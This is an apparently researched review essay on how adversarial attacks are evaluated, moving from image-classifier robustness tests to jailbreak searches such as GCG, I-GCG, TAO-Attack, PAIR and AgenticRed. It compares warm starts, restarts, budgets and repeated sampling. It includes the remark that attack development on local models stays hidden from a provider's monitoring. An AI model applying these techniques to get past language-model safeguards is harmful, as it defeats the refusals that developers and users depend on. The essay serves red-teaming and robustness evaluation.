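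In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the output directions that led to successful attacks were not evenly spread, and that each defence had its own bias. To give later rounds a warm start, their program records the successful directions from the first round of runs and favours similar ones. It also stops attacking the images that look hardest. On nearly 50 models, it achieved lower robust accuracy than existing methods with about a tenth of the steps on average. Part of this gain comes from using more of the steps on easier images, so it doesn't measure the value of better starts alone.

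### AutoAttack and the value of different attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a minimum test for every new defence. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as a success if any of them works:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
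- Auto-PGD with a different loss is unaffected if the classifier scales all its scores up or down. It makes one run towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine wrong labels as targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, with a limit of 5,000 queries to the classifier.

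The paper's introduction mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack, but the detailed set-up uses no random restarts for the first attack and nine target labels for each of the next two. Croce and Hein had compared these options for Auto-PGD with the new loss. Outside MNIST, nine targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy than five random restarts on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 points. The targeted version's extra runs may explain part of its advantage.

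AutoAttack was tested on 49 published models whose outputs contain no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. It fell from 66.9% to 26.9% for one CIFAR-10 model and from 64.3% to zero for one MNIST model. The exception was a model that had originally been evaluated with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.81%, and AutoAttack found 52.84%.

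Much of the improvement came from varying the attack. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and another random start will usually have the same problem. On one such model, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.7% with the usual loss and 41.2% with the new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends repeating attacks that use random starts and adding substantially different attacks, because attacks closely related to PGD rarely give different results.

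AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. On one model, its Square Attack left 20.4% of images correctly labelled. With twice the queries and ten restarts, this fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

The same attack can also vary in strength between implementations. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues scored attack programs in *Evaluating the Evaluators* by how close they came to the best known result at every perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

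### Checking whether the search itself failed

Adding more attacks is expensive and may not reveal why an earlier one failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks for problems in the search:

| Check | Sign of a problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the faulty component |
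| Unstable predictions | The loss varies greatly between nearly identical images | Average the loss over small random changes |
| Silent success | The run found a working image but returned a later one that failed | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack works on a simplified copy but not on the full defence | Attack the full defence |
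| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a limit on pixel changes | Change the loss |

The last check works because an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image could turn it into a picture of something else. This means a successful input certainly exists, so any failure must come from the search.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to defences whose original tests were known to be flawed, using 100 images for each. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to zero when they increased the steps from 10 to 100. Another's fell from 67% to 9% after they averaged the loss, took more steps and had the program return the best image it found. They also found the silent-success bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

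They warn that passing all six checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack. None of the checks compares different starting points, so a run that converges smoothly to a weak local optimum can pass them all. Detecting this failure still requires restarts.

### When random starts add little

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched the parts of AutoAttack on and off to see which ones mattered. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, three of which were robust without hiding their gradients. On these three, starting from a random point instead of the original image changed the final success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and not always upwards.

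The two Auto-PGD attacks also produced nearly all the successes. On one model they succeeded on 32.2% of images, and adding FAB and Square Attack left that figure unchanged while raising the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. Square Attack did raise the success rate on the fourth model, from 75.6% to 86.5%. That model had obfuscated gradients, meaning that its gradients were a poor guide for an attack.

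This is good evidence that a short sequence is enough for some well-trained classifiers. It is weaker evidence about restarts, because Melis and colleagues compared one random start with one fixed start, not one start with many. Their result is compatible with the finding by Mosbach and colleagues, who needed thousands of starts to break logit squeezing. An evaluator who doesn't yet know which kind of model they are testing can't safely skip the extra runs and attacks.

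### What carries over to text

Claims about an image classifier's robustness usually include a precise limit on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim of robustness is typically either impossible to refute or trivially false unless it states a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A precise limit can also make it possible to prove a minimum accuracy. One MNIST classifier had an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.32% against any attack within the limit, so further search could lower the result by at most 0.64 percentage points.

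Attacks on chatbots have no agreed limit of this kind. A prompt can have any length and style, and there is no standard measure of how far it may depart from the original request. Without a clearly defined set of allowed inputs, a random start isn't clearly defined either. PGD can draw each pixel uniformly from its range, but someone who attacks a chatbot must choose whether to start from random tokens, written templates or earlier successes. Text is also discrete, so an attack can't adjust a token gradually as it can a pixel's brightness. The similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found across restarts on images may not occur in a search over token swaps, such as GCG.

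The advice to vary both the attack and the starting point also applies to text, as does the warning about starting points that differ only on the surface. Two prompts can share few words and still get the same refusal, so the target model's responses are a better measure of how varied the starting points are than the wording of the prompts.

Repeated attacks can also succeed by chance if the target model's outputs are random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that gives random outputs and can reject an image instead of labelling it. If an evaluator submits even an unaltered image often enough, the classifier will probably reject it at least once, which can lower the measured accuracy. Most of the classifiers in this section always give the same output for the same image, but chatbots usually sample their responses, so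 a restart against a chatbot provides both a new starting point and another random draw. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can send the final prompt from each run several times and compare the prompts' success rates.

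## How much does the starting point change the outcome of an attack on a language model?

People who attack language models use three kinds of starting point. An *arbitrary* start, such as a row of exclamation marks or random tokens, contains no information about what works. A *warm* start comes from an earlier search and is usually a suffix that worked on an easier request. A *human-written* start is a seed prompt or a set of example strategies meant to get past refusals.

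Replacing one arbitrary starting point with another seems to have little effect on the average success rate. A warm start can raise it substantially. In three comparisons on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, the increase was 8 to 32 percentage points. Human-written starts probably help too, but few studies have measured their effect separately, because most attacks that use them also use a different search method.

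### How GCG moves away from its start

How much the starting point matters depends partly on how easily the search can move away from it. GCG moves away slowly because each step replaces only one token, which it chooses using an approximation based on the current suffix.

Let x be the request, s the current suffix and t the target phrase, which is the set phrase of compliance that GCG aims for. The loss is

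$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid x, s),$$

where p is the probability that the target model begins its answer with t. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible swaps at every step, far too many to test. GCG therefore estimates their effects from the gradient. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space. Suppose position i holds a token with embedding eᵢ, and a candidate replacement has embedding eᵥ. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, explain that GCG in effect relies on the approximation

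$$L(e_v) \approx L(e_i) + \nabla L^{\top}(e_v - e_i),$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at eᵢ. This treats the loss as an even slope. For a given position, only the term ∇Lᵀeᵥ differs between candidates, so the program ranks the tokens by it and shortlists those with the lowest values, for example the best 256. It computes the actual loss only for a random batch of swaps from these shortlists.

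The estimate is reliable only close to the current token, and most tokens are not close. For example, if embeddings had two dimensions, the current token were at (0, 0) and the gradient were (1, 0), the loss would fall to the left. A token at (−1, 0) would have a predicted improvement of 1. A token at (−2, 5) would have a predicted improvement of 2 and rank higher, although most of the move is sideways and the slope may be quite different there. Xu and colleagues therefore filter the candidates by direction before considering the size of the move. In a small test, adding this filter to GCG raised its success rate from 55% to 65%.

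The gradient is computed at the current suffix, so two searches with different starts have different shortlists of replacement tokens from the first step. A search also needs at least 20 steps to replace every token of a 20-token start. A default run of 500 steps is long enough for that, but each replacement must beat the other swaps in its batch.

### Arbitrary starts

In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an attack on one randomly chosen request, starting from four suffixes that each repeated a different symbol. The loss fell at different speeds. They concluded that the starting suffix affects how quickly the attack converges, but that the best one is hard to find.

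Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison over a set of requests, using two attacks derived from GCG. I-GCG, which Jia and colleagues developed, uses a longer target phrase and can swap several tokens in one step. TAO-Attack adds the direction filter and a loss that also penalizes refusals after the target phrase.

| Repeated symbol | I-GCG: success | I-GCG: average steps | TAO-Attack: success | TAO-Attack: average steps |
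|---|---|---|---|---|
| @ | 65% | 611 | 95% | 201 |
| # | 60% | 666 | 90% | 326 |
| ! | 65% | 582 | 100% | 243 |

The target was apparently Llama-2-7B-Chat, since the figures for exclamation marks match the paper's other results on that model. Every success rate is a multiple of five, which suggests that the test used only 20 requests, as some other experiments in the paper did. If so, the difference between 60% and 65% is a single request. With 13 successes out of 20, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so this test could easily miss a real difference of ten points. It does show that the choice of search matters far more than the choice of symbol, since TAO-Attack was ahead by at least 30 points from every start.

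Similar totals don't mean that the starts are interchangeable on each request. I-GCG succeeded on about 13, 12 and 13 requests from the three starts. If the same requests failed each time, running all three searches and counting any success would still give about 65%. If success from one start were independent of success from another, the combined rate would be

$$1 - 0.35 \times 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.95.$$

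The totals are compatible with either case, so an evaluator needs the results for each request, not just the average for each symbol, to know whether restarts are worthwhile.

### Warm starts from an easier request

Jia and colleagues also noticed that GCG made much faster progress on some requests than on others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, requests about fraud were relatively easy and requests for pornography were hard. They turned this into a method that they call easy-to-hard initialization:

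1. Choose a request from the fraud category at random.
2. Run I-GCG on it to obtain a suffix.
3. Use that suffix as the starting point for all the other requests.

The idea is that the searches have much in common because every target phrase begins in a similar way. A suffix that makes the model more likely to comply with one request may therefore be close to a suffix that works for another.

Adding the warm start to ordinary GCG raised the success rate on 50 requests from 54% to 68% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64. The averages apparently leave out failed attacks, because 32% of the requests failed with the warm start, and counting each failure as even 300 steps would put the average above 64. The seven extra successes could partly be luck, but an eightfold drop in steps is hard to explain that way.

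This experiment may still overstate the effect of the starting point alone. Jia and colleagues made the starting suffix with the full I-GCG method, so the run labelled GCG with a warm start also gained some benefit from I-GCG's other improvements.

In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues tested I-GCG and TAO-Attack both with a warm start and with a fixed one. The table combines their results on Llama-2-7B-Chat with those of Jia and colleagues.

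| Search | Ordinary or fixed start | Warm start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 68% | 14 points |
| I-GCG | 68% | 100% | 32 points |
| TAO-Attack | 92% | 100% | 8 points |

Xu and colleagues allowed searches from the fixed start up to 1,000 steps per request, and searches from the warm start only 500, after an initial 1,000 steps on one easy request. For I-GCG, a better start therefore helped more than doubling the step limit.

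The warm start also accounts for much of I-GCG's advantage over ordinary GCG. With it, I-GCG succeeds 100% of the time against GCG's 54%, a lead of 46 points. From a fixed start, the lead shrinks to 14 points. This comparison may be slightly unfair to I-GCG, which might need more steps from a poor start. Jia and colleagues report that, with an ordinary start, I-GCG's longer target phrase alone raised GCG's success rate to 82%. That took an average of 955 steps, so a limit of 1,000 may have cut many searches short.

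The benefit of a warm start also varies with the target model. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, replacing the warm start with the fixed one lowered I-GCG's success rate from 100% to 80% but left TAO-Attack's at 100%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, I-GCG and TAO-Attack both reached 100% from the fixed start, in an average of 66 and 21 steps respectively, so a warm start could reduce the number of steps but not raise the success rate.

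Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion proposed a similar technique, self-transfer, at about the same time. According to Jia and colleagues, the three applied it to random search, which tries random changes without using gradients. Their attack also begins with a long template written by hand, so its success rate reflects human work as well as an earlier search.

### Starts that people write

A human-written start can bring the search closer to success before the first step. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* by computing the average loss over all requests before running any attack. They then replaced the standard target phrase with one in the style that each model normally uses for harmless requests, and added a short suffix in plain English with instructions for how to begin the reply.

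| Set-up before any search | Loss, Llama-2-7B | Loss, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard target phrase, no suffix | 2.22 | 3.13 |
| Phrase in the model's own style, no suffix | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| The same phrase with one written instruction | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Final phrase and written suffix | 0.73 | 0.54 |

On Llama-3-8B, the new phrase accounts for 1.86 of the total fall of 2.59. The phrase changes the goal of the search, so it isn't strictly a better starting point. The written suffix accounts for the remaining 0.73, and for 0.64 on Llama-2-7B. Reporting only the top and bottom rows would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the starting point.

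An attack can also lower the loss and still fail, because a model can begin with the target phrase and then refuse, as both Jia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues point out. The figures show that a few words of ordinary English can achieve some of the loss reduction that GCG would otherwise get by swapping tokens, but they don't show how much of the final success rate is due to those words.

The genetic attack AutoDAN depends more heavily on human work. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *CCJA* that it needs a hand-written prompt to start from and an outside language model to mutate it. In their tests, AutoDAN did worse than GCG on Llama-2 (56% against 65%) and better on Llama-3 (70% against 51%). AutoDAN starts from a human-written prompt and GCG from an arbitrary one, but the two attacks also search in completely different ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the start.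 Isolating it would require running AutoDAN from several starting prompts and keeping everything else the same.

In some attacks, the start continues to affect the search at every step. Zhou and colleagues ask the target model itself to write an opening passage, then alter that passage until the model complies. So that the text stays readable, their program minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}},$$

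where the first loss is low when the model is likely to comply and the second is low when the passage resembles the original. The weight β sets the balance between them. With a high β, the search can't move far from its start however long it runs, so extra steps can't fully make up for a poor opening passage. A new opening passage might.

### First populations and example strategies

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of how a starting population affects the outcome. Its system evolves whole attack programs. GPT-5 is given an archive of existing programs with their success rates, and it writes three new programs in each generation. The system tests each new program on 16 requests, then tests the best one on 50 and adds it to the archive.

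The archive began with two human-designed programs. Self-Refine, which has a model criticize and revise its own output, succeeded on 4% of requests against Llama-2-7B. The other, a judge-guided search, succeeded on about 50%. It repeatedly ranks and refines pieces of reasoning about how to attack, using the judge's confidence as a score. From this archive, the system produced a program that succeeded on 96% within six generations.

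Yuan and colleagues then removed the judge-guided search from the archive and started again. This time the system stopped improving after the second generation. GPT-5 still had every function it needed to write a judge-guided search, and by the second generation it had built something similar. But its early programs relied heavily on mutating prompts, and the later ones were less robust than those from the full archive. The examples GPT-5 received seem to have limited what it tried.

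For comparison, having GPT-5 write one candidate per generation instead of three lowered the best result by only 6%. The finding about the archive is less certain than it looks, because Yuan and colleagues used three random seeds to test the finished programs but didn't measure how much results would vary if they repeated the ten-generation search from the same archive. An unlucky search could also stall after two generations.

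Some of the starting knowledge came from GPT-5 itself. In one search, its programs used previously published attack templates in all ten generations and previously published techniques for suppressing refusals in eight. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, the system barely improved on its archive. DeepSeek-R1's programs made much less use of seed instructions from earlier research, which may be part of the reason. Emptying the archive would therefore not give this kind of search an arbitrary start, because the model that writes the programs was trained on text about many attacks.

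*Speciation* sorts a population of prompts into groups of similar ones and uses the groups to choose which prompts become parents, which makes one successful family less likely to take over. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, drew 100 starting questions from two public datasets and scored the target model's responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. Over five runs of each method, the peak score was about 0.73 with speciation and 0.47 without it. Both methods drew on the same pool of questions, so the gap comes from how the search used them. Shelar and Desell say that larger sets of starting questions are needed to find out whether new kinds of toxic response would keep appearing.

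In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), a later study, Shelar and Desell traced successful prompts back to their seeds. Every run began with the same 50 prompts and ended after 2,000 evaluations. In two versions of the search, the 50 best prompts had the same median score, 0.80, but their ancestry was very different:

- One version grouped prompts whose embeddings were close together. It produced 21 groups whose best prompt scored above 0.9, and these came from 20 different seed topics.
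- The other version grouped prompts if a language model judged that they implied each other. It left 70 prompts with scores above 0.9 outside any group. These came from only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single seed about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases.

Judged by scores alone, the two versions were equally good, but in the version that grouped prompts by implication, nearly half of the high-scoring prompts depended on a single one of the 50 seeds. If the original sample had left out that seed, the result might have been noticeably worse, or another seed might have taken its place.

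The study can't show which, because all ten runs of each version started from the same initial population of 50 prompts. The runs differed only in their random choices, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation that a different initial population would cause. Shelar and Desell propose repeating the comparison with several initial populations and starting all the versions from the same one each time.

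### When the search makes up for the start

Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, report what seems to be the opposite result. Their attack is a conversation in which an attacker model first plans five questions that lead gradually from a harmless topic to the harmful request. After each answer, it rewrites all the remaining questions. It also removes the target model's warnings from the record of the conversation.

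Tang and colleagues tried three ways of writing the initial path. They began with people or events connected to the topic, gave the attacker model examples of earlier paths, or simply told it to write a path that ends with the request. In tests on 50 requests and six target models, their method had a higher success rate than asking the planned questions unchanged, with all three kinds of path. They attribute the method's high success rates on the GPT and Llama models to the later revisions, and say that it doesn't rely on the initial path the way earlier methods did.

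In a related test with one kind of path, using the full method with revisions instead of the unchanged path raised the success rate from 34% to 80% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 78% to 92% on GPT-4o, and from 24% to 34% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This is good evidence that the method works from more than one start, but weaker evidence that the start is unimportant. For each request, Tang and colleagues used three paths of each kind and counted a success if any of them worked, which makes good and bad starts look more alike. Suppose a path of one kind succeeds 50% of the time and a path of another kind 80%. With three independent paths, the rates become 1 − 0.5³ = 88% and 1 − 0.2³ = 99%, so a difference of 30 points shrinks to about 12. A language model also wrote every path for the specific request, so none was arbitrary in the way a row of exclamation marks is.

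The result still fits with the other experiments. An attack that can rewrite every remaining question after each answer doesn't have to keep much of its start, while GCG has to replace its start token by token. TAO-Attack, the strongest of the three suffix searches, also lost the least when it began from punctuation. Lourenço and colleagues made the general point that a good start matters most when the search is short. A search that makes large, useful changes soon becomes independent of where it began, as a long search eventually does.

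### The search that a good start hides

A warm start contains the result of earlier work, and the reported number of steps or queries usually leaves that work out. If the start took C steps to produce, n requests share it, and each request then needs c more steps, the average cost per request is

$$\frac{C}{n} + c.$$

For easy-to-hard initialization, finding the starting suffix can add few steps per request. Xu and colleagues spent 1,000 steps on theirs. If the suffix that Jia and colleagues used took as many, spreading those steps over 50 requests would add 20 to each and raise the average from 64 to 84, still far below the 510 steps of ordinary GCG. For a single request, the total would be 1,064 steps, about twice as many as ordinary GCG. The warm start would take fewer steps overall once it was used on at least three requests. These totals leave out the runs that showed which requests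 were easy.

Training an attacker model takes much more computation. Sun and colleagues began with their written suffixes, used a language model to extend them, and repeatedly trained that model on the versions that worked. Training took 1.5 to 2 days on eight A100 processors, or 288 to 384 processor-hours. The finished model produces many suffixes in a few seconds, but its training took 33 to 44 processor-minutes for each of the 520 requests in the training set. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to make one GCG suffix on the same type of processor. At that rate, the trained model saves processor time only after roughly 900 to 1,150 requests, although it also succeeds more often on well-defended models.

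Yuan and colleagues report that an attack program evolved against Llama-2-7B needed an average of 94 queries per success against GPT-5.1. Developing such a program took ten generations. In each one, the system tested three candidates on 16 requests and the best of them on another 50, so the whole search involved about

$$10 \times (3 \times 16 + 50) = 980$$

trials, each of which could contain many queries. These went to a small open model that the researchers ran themselves, so the operator of GPT-5.1 would never have seen them. The 94 queries are the right figure for someone who monitors GPT-5.1 for suspicious activity, but they greatly understate the effort behind the attack.

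Human work is harder to count because there is no obvious way to convert it into queries. Sun and colleagues say that the hand-written template in the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues required significant effort. Published seeds have also been selected, since people share the prompts that worked and discard the rest. Sun and colleagues compared different kinds of suffix before they chose their own. A prompt that works on the first query may therefore have been found after hundreds of failures that nobody recorded.

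One reply is that real attackers don't start from nothing either. Jia and colleagues mention a public website that collects hand-written jailbreak prompts, and Xu and colleagues cite a study that gathered more than 1,400 of them. Once a good template is public, other attackers can use it without repeating the work of creating it. An evaluator who starts only from random tokens would then overestimate how much work an attack takes. To estimate the risk from today's attackers, evaluators should therefore give their search the best starting points those attackers could find.

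That is a strong argument for using warm starts, but some comparisons should still count the work that went into finding them. If one attack starts from a refined template and another from punctuation, the difference in their query counts is weak evidence of which search is better. A well-known template can also stop working if a developer trains a new model to refuse it, and the attack then loses its advantage until someone finds a replacement. How long that takes depends on how much work the original search took, which the low query count left out.

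## With a fixed budget, is it better to search longer or to start again?

An evaluator with a budget of 500 steps can use them all on one run, divide them among ten independent runs of 50 steps, or start ten shorter runs and continue only the most promising. Many tests of restarts don't help with this choice, because each restart added to the total effort. In the few experiments that hold the budget fixed, several short runs often beat one long run, but much of the gain depends on how the evaluator chooses among them. Reading more responses to the prompts already found can take even less effort than either approach.

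PAIR has the same trade-off between the number of parallel streams, N, and the number of refinements in each, K, and makes at most N × K attempts. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a few long streams suit tasks that need a lot of refinement, while many short ones suit a shallow search over a broad range of prompts. It found the second approach effective and used 30 streams of three attempts. Franco's eight streams of up to twelve attempts have a similar maximum total (96 against 90), but each stream can run four times as long.

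### Dropping weak runs early

Successive halving is a compromise between one long run and many short ones. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to choosing settings for machine-learning programs. For a search with n runs and a budget of B steps, it works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ n rounds.
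2. In each round, give every remaining run the same number of additional steps.
3. Compare the current losses and drop the worse half of the runs.
4. Repeat until one run is left.

With eight runs and 480 steps, each of the three rounds gets 160 steps:

| Round | Runs | Additional steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 |

The winning run receives 140 of the 480 steps. An equal split would have given each of the eight runs 60 steps, and a single run would have received all 480.

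The method works if early losses are a good guide to later ones. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the losses that two runs would eventually reach, with ν₁ lower, and suppose that after t steps each run is within γ(t) of its final loss. The comparison is certain to favour the better run once

$$\gamma(t) < \frac{\nu_2 - \nu_1}{2}.$$

For example, if two runs would end at losses of 0.4 and 1.0, each must be within 0.3 of its final loss for a comparison to reliably pick the better one. Runs that will finish close together take longer to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one also makes less difference to the final loss.

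In practice, nobody knows γ(t), so, as Jamieson and Talwalkar point out, we can never rule out that a poor-looking run would have become the best. Even so, their method typically reached about the same accuracy as the baselines ten times faster.

The evaluator must still decide how many runs to start. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) recommends few runs if differences in quality take a long time to appear, and many if they appear quickly or if most random starts are poor. If the evaluator doesn't know which applies, the paper's algorithm tries several ways of splitting the budget between the number of runs and their length. If no run may exceed 81 steps, the broadest split in the default version starts 81 runs with one step each, and the narrowest gives five runs the full 81 steps. Trying several splits protects against a bad choice, but it uses part of the budget on unsuitable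 ones.

Dropping attack runs because their loss is high can also discard a suffix that works. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the GCG suffix with the lowest loss may still fail.

### Ten short runs against one long one

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared one 500-step GCG run with BOSS, their staged search, which also uses 500 steps in total. BOSS makes ten runs of 30 steps, picks four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 more steps, so no suffix receives more than 80. It then chooses the final suffix from the ten early candidates and the four continued ones.

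Unlike in most attacks described so far, a single suffix has to work on many requests. Xiao and colleagues optimized the suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights guided the search, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. These are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 3.5 points, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

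All ten runs start from the same suffix and differ only in their random choices. The experiment therefore doesn't test different starting points, which might make the runs more varied.

BOSS also changes how the program chooses between suffixes. GCG minimizes the average loss over the training requests, but a suffix with a lower average can work on fewer requests. Suppose suffix A has a loss of 0.1 on ten requests and 1.5 on the other ten, while suffix B has a loss of 0.9 on all twenty. A has the lower average, 0.8 against 0.9, but if the model complies whenever the loss is below 1, A works on only ten requests and B works on all twenty.

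To avoid this mistake, BOSS first calculates each suffix's coverage, the share of training requests on which its loss is below a threshold. It sets aside suffixes whose coverage is well below the best, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of their average loss on all training requests and their average loss on the hardest half. BOSS uses these criteria to pick the four suffixes that continue and again to pick the final one.

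### How much of the gain comes from breadth?

Xiao and colleagues also tested two partial versions, each using the new criteria for one of the two choices and the ordinary average loss for the other. They repeated the experiment with I-GCG and with GJO, a variant of GCG that places fewer constraints on the response. The table shows success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | One long run | Short runs, new criteria for continuation only | Short runs, new criteria for final choice only | Short runs, new criteria for both |
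|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

For GCG, using the new criteria for the final choice as well as for continuation adds 23.7 points (from 55.0% to 78.7%). This is two thirds of the total gain of 35 points, and it requires no additional search.

The table lacks a version with many short runs that uses the average loss for both choices, which would show the effect of breadth alone. If the gains from the two choices simply add up, that version would have a success rate of

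$$55.0 + 65.2 - 78.7 = 41.5\%,$$

slightly below the single long run. The same calculation gives 42.0% for I-GCG, 12 points above its long run, and 56.9% for GJO, 7 points below. The gains may not add up in this way, so these are only rough estimates. They do show that the results are compatible with breadth alone helping one attack and harming another.

A test that varies the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps gives better evidence for breadth. Across seven other models, starting with several runs generally gave a higher average success rate than starting with one, and the best number was often around ten. More runs did not always help. Sixteen runs of 30 steps, for example, would leave only 20 steps for continuing the best ones. The test also doesn't fully isolate the effect of breadth, because more runs produce more suffixes to select from. A useful comparison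 would save suffixes throughout one long run and apply the same selection criteria to them.

BOSS reportedly cut the search time from 471 minutes to 195 for GCG, from 410 to 172 for I-GCG and from 340 to 166 for GJO. Xiao and colleagues attribute the speedup to the staged search, but dividing 500 steps among several runs shouldn't make each step faster. The speedup might come from running several searches in parallel, which could use the processor more fully, or from some other difference between the two programs. Until someone explains it, the comparison at equal steps is more trustworthy than the claim that the search takes less than half the time.

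In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues repeat the test with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the model that guides the search. GCG's success rate on that model rises from 70.5% to 81.0%, I-GCG's from 23.5% to 78.5% and GJO's from 71.5% to 72.5%. According to the caption, all the standard deviations in this table are placeholders, so we can't tell whether GJO's one-point gain is more than noise.

### When a longer search does better

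*Claudini* (2026) provides weak evidence against restarts. AI agents wrote and tested new versions of suffix attacks, each with a fixed amount of computation. One early version combined GCG with several restarts and reached an average loss of 5.241. A later version used a single run and reached 4.150 (lower is better). The versions also differed in other ways, such as their parameter schedules, so restarts may not explain the difference.

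Instead of starting a new run when a search stopped improving, the agents also tried changing a few tokens and continuing. The best program in a test against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, used this technique, which Lourenço and colleagues call iterated local search. It succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another agent's program reached 75% without the technique, so most of the advantage probably came from other changes.

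Picking the best of many runs can produce gains that don't carry over to new requests. One agent began to search systematically over random seeds and to start each run from the previous best suffix. This greatly reduced the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones. An evaluator choosing a suffix that must work on many requests should therefore measure its success on requests that weren't used to choose it.

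Refining for more rounds raised the success rate much more than adding parallel searches in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), which adds distracting elements to the screen to attack AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. After one round of refinement, the success rate was 11.07% with one search and 24.18% with three. After five rounds, it was 49.15% with one search and 50.96% with three. Three searches can use three times the budget of one, so their small advantage at five rounds is even stronger evidence for searching longer.

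### Reading more responses

All these comparisons are about finding a prompt. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that an evaluator can also spend the budget on more responses to a prompt already found. Chat models sample their answers, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next attempt, but most published attacks that optimize a prompt use only one response to it.

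Generating another response takes far less computation than running another optimization step. Beyer and colleagues measured the computation for one step and for one response of 256 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. A step of PAIR takes as much computation as 35 responses, a step of GCG as much as 92, and a step of AutoDAN as much as 322. For REINFORCE-GCG, a variant that uses a judge's scores to guide the search, the figure is 392.

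The next table shows what this means for GCG on 100 requests. Two of the models have extra protection. One is Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence, and the other is a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to return to a refusal after it has begun to comply. The cost column is measured in responses, with each step counted as 92 responses.

| GCG steps | Responses read | Cost | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
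|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 461 | 11% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 510 | 44% | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| 250 | 1 | 23,001 | 20% | 37% | 2% | 4% |
| 250 | 50 | 23,050 | 87% | 79% | 11% | 52% |

On every model, a five-step search with 50 sampled responses succeeds at least as often as a 250-step search with one response, using about a forty-fifth of the compute. The longer search is still worthwhile on the deeply aligned model if the evaluator reads more than one response. It raises the success rate from 4% to 52% with 50 responses, but only from 0% to 4% with one. Of the two unprotected models, Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one response but less robust with 50.

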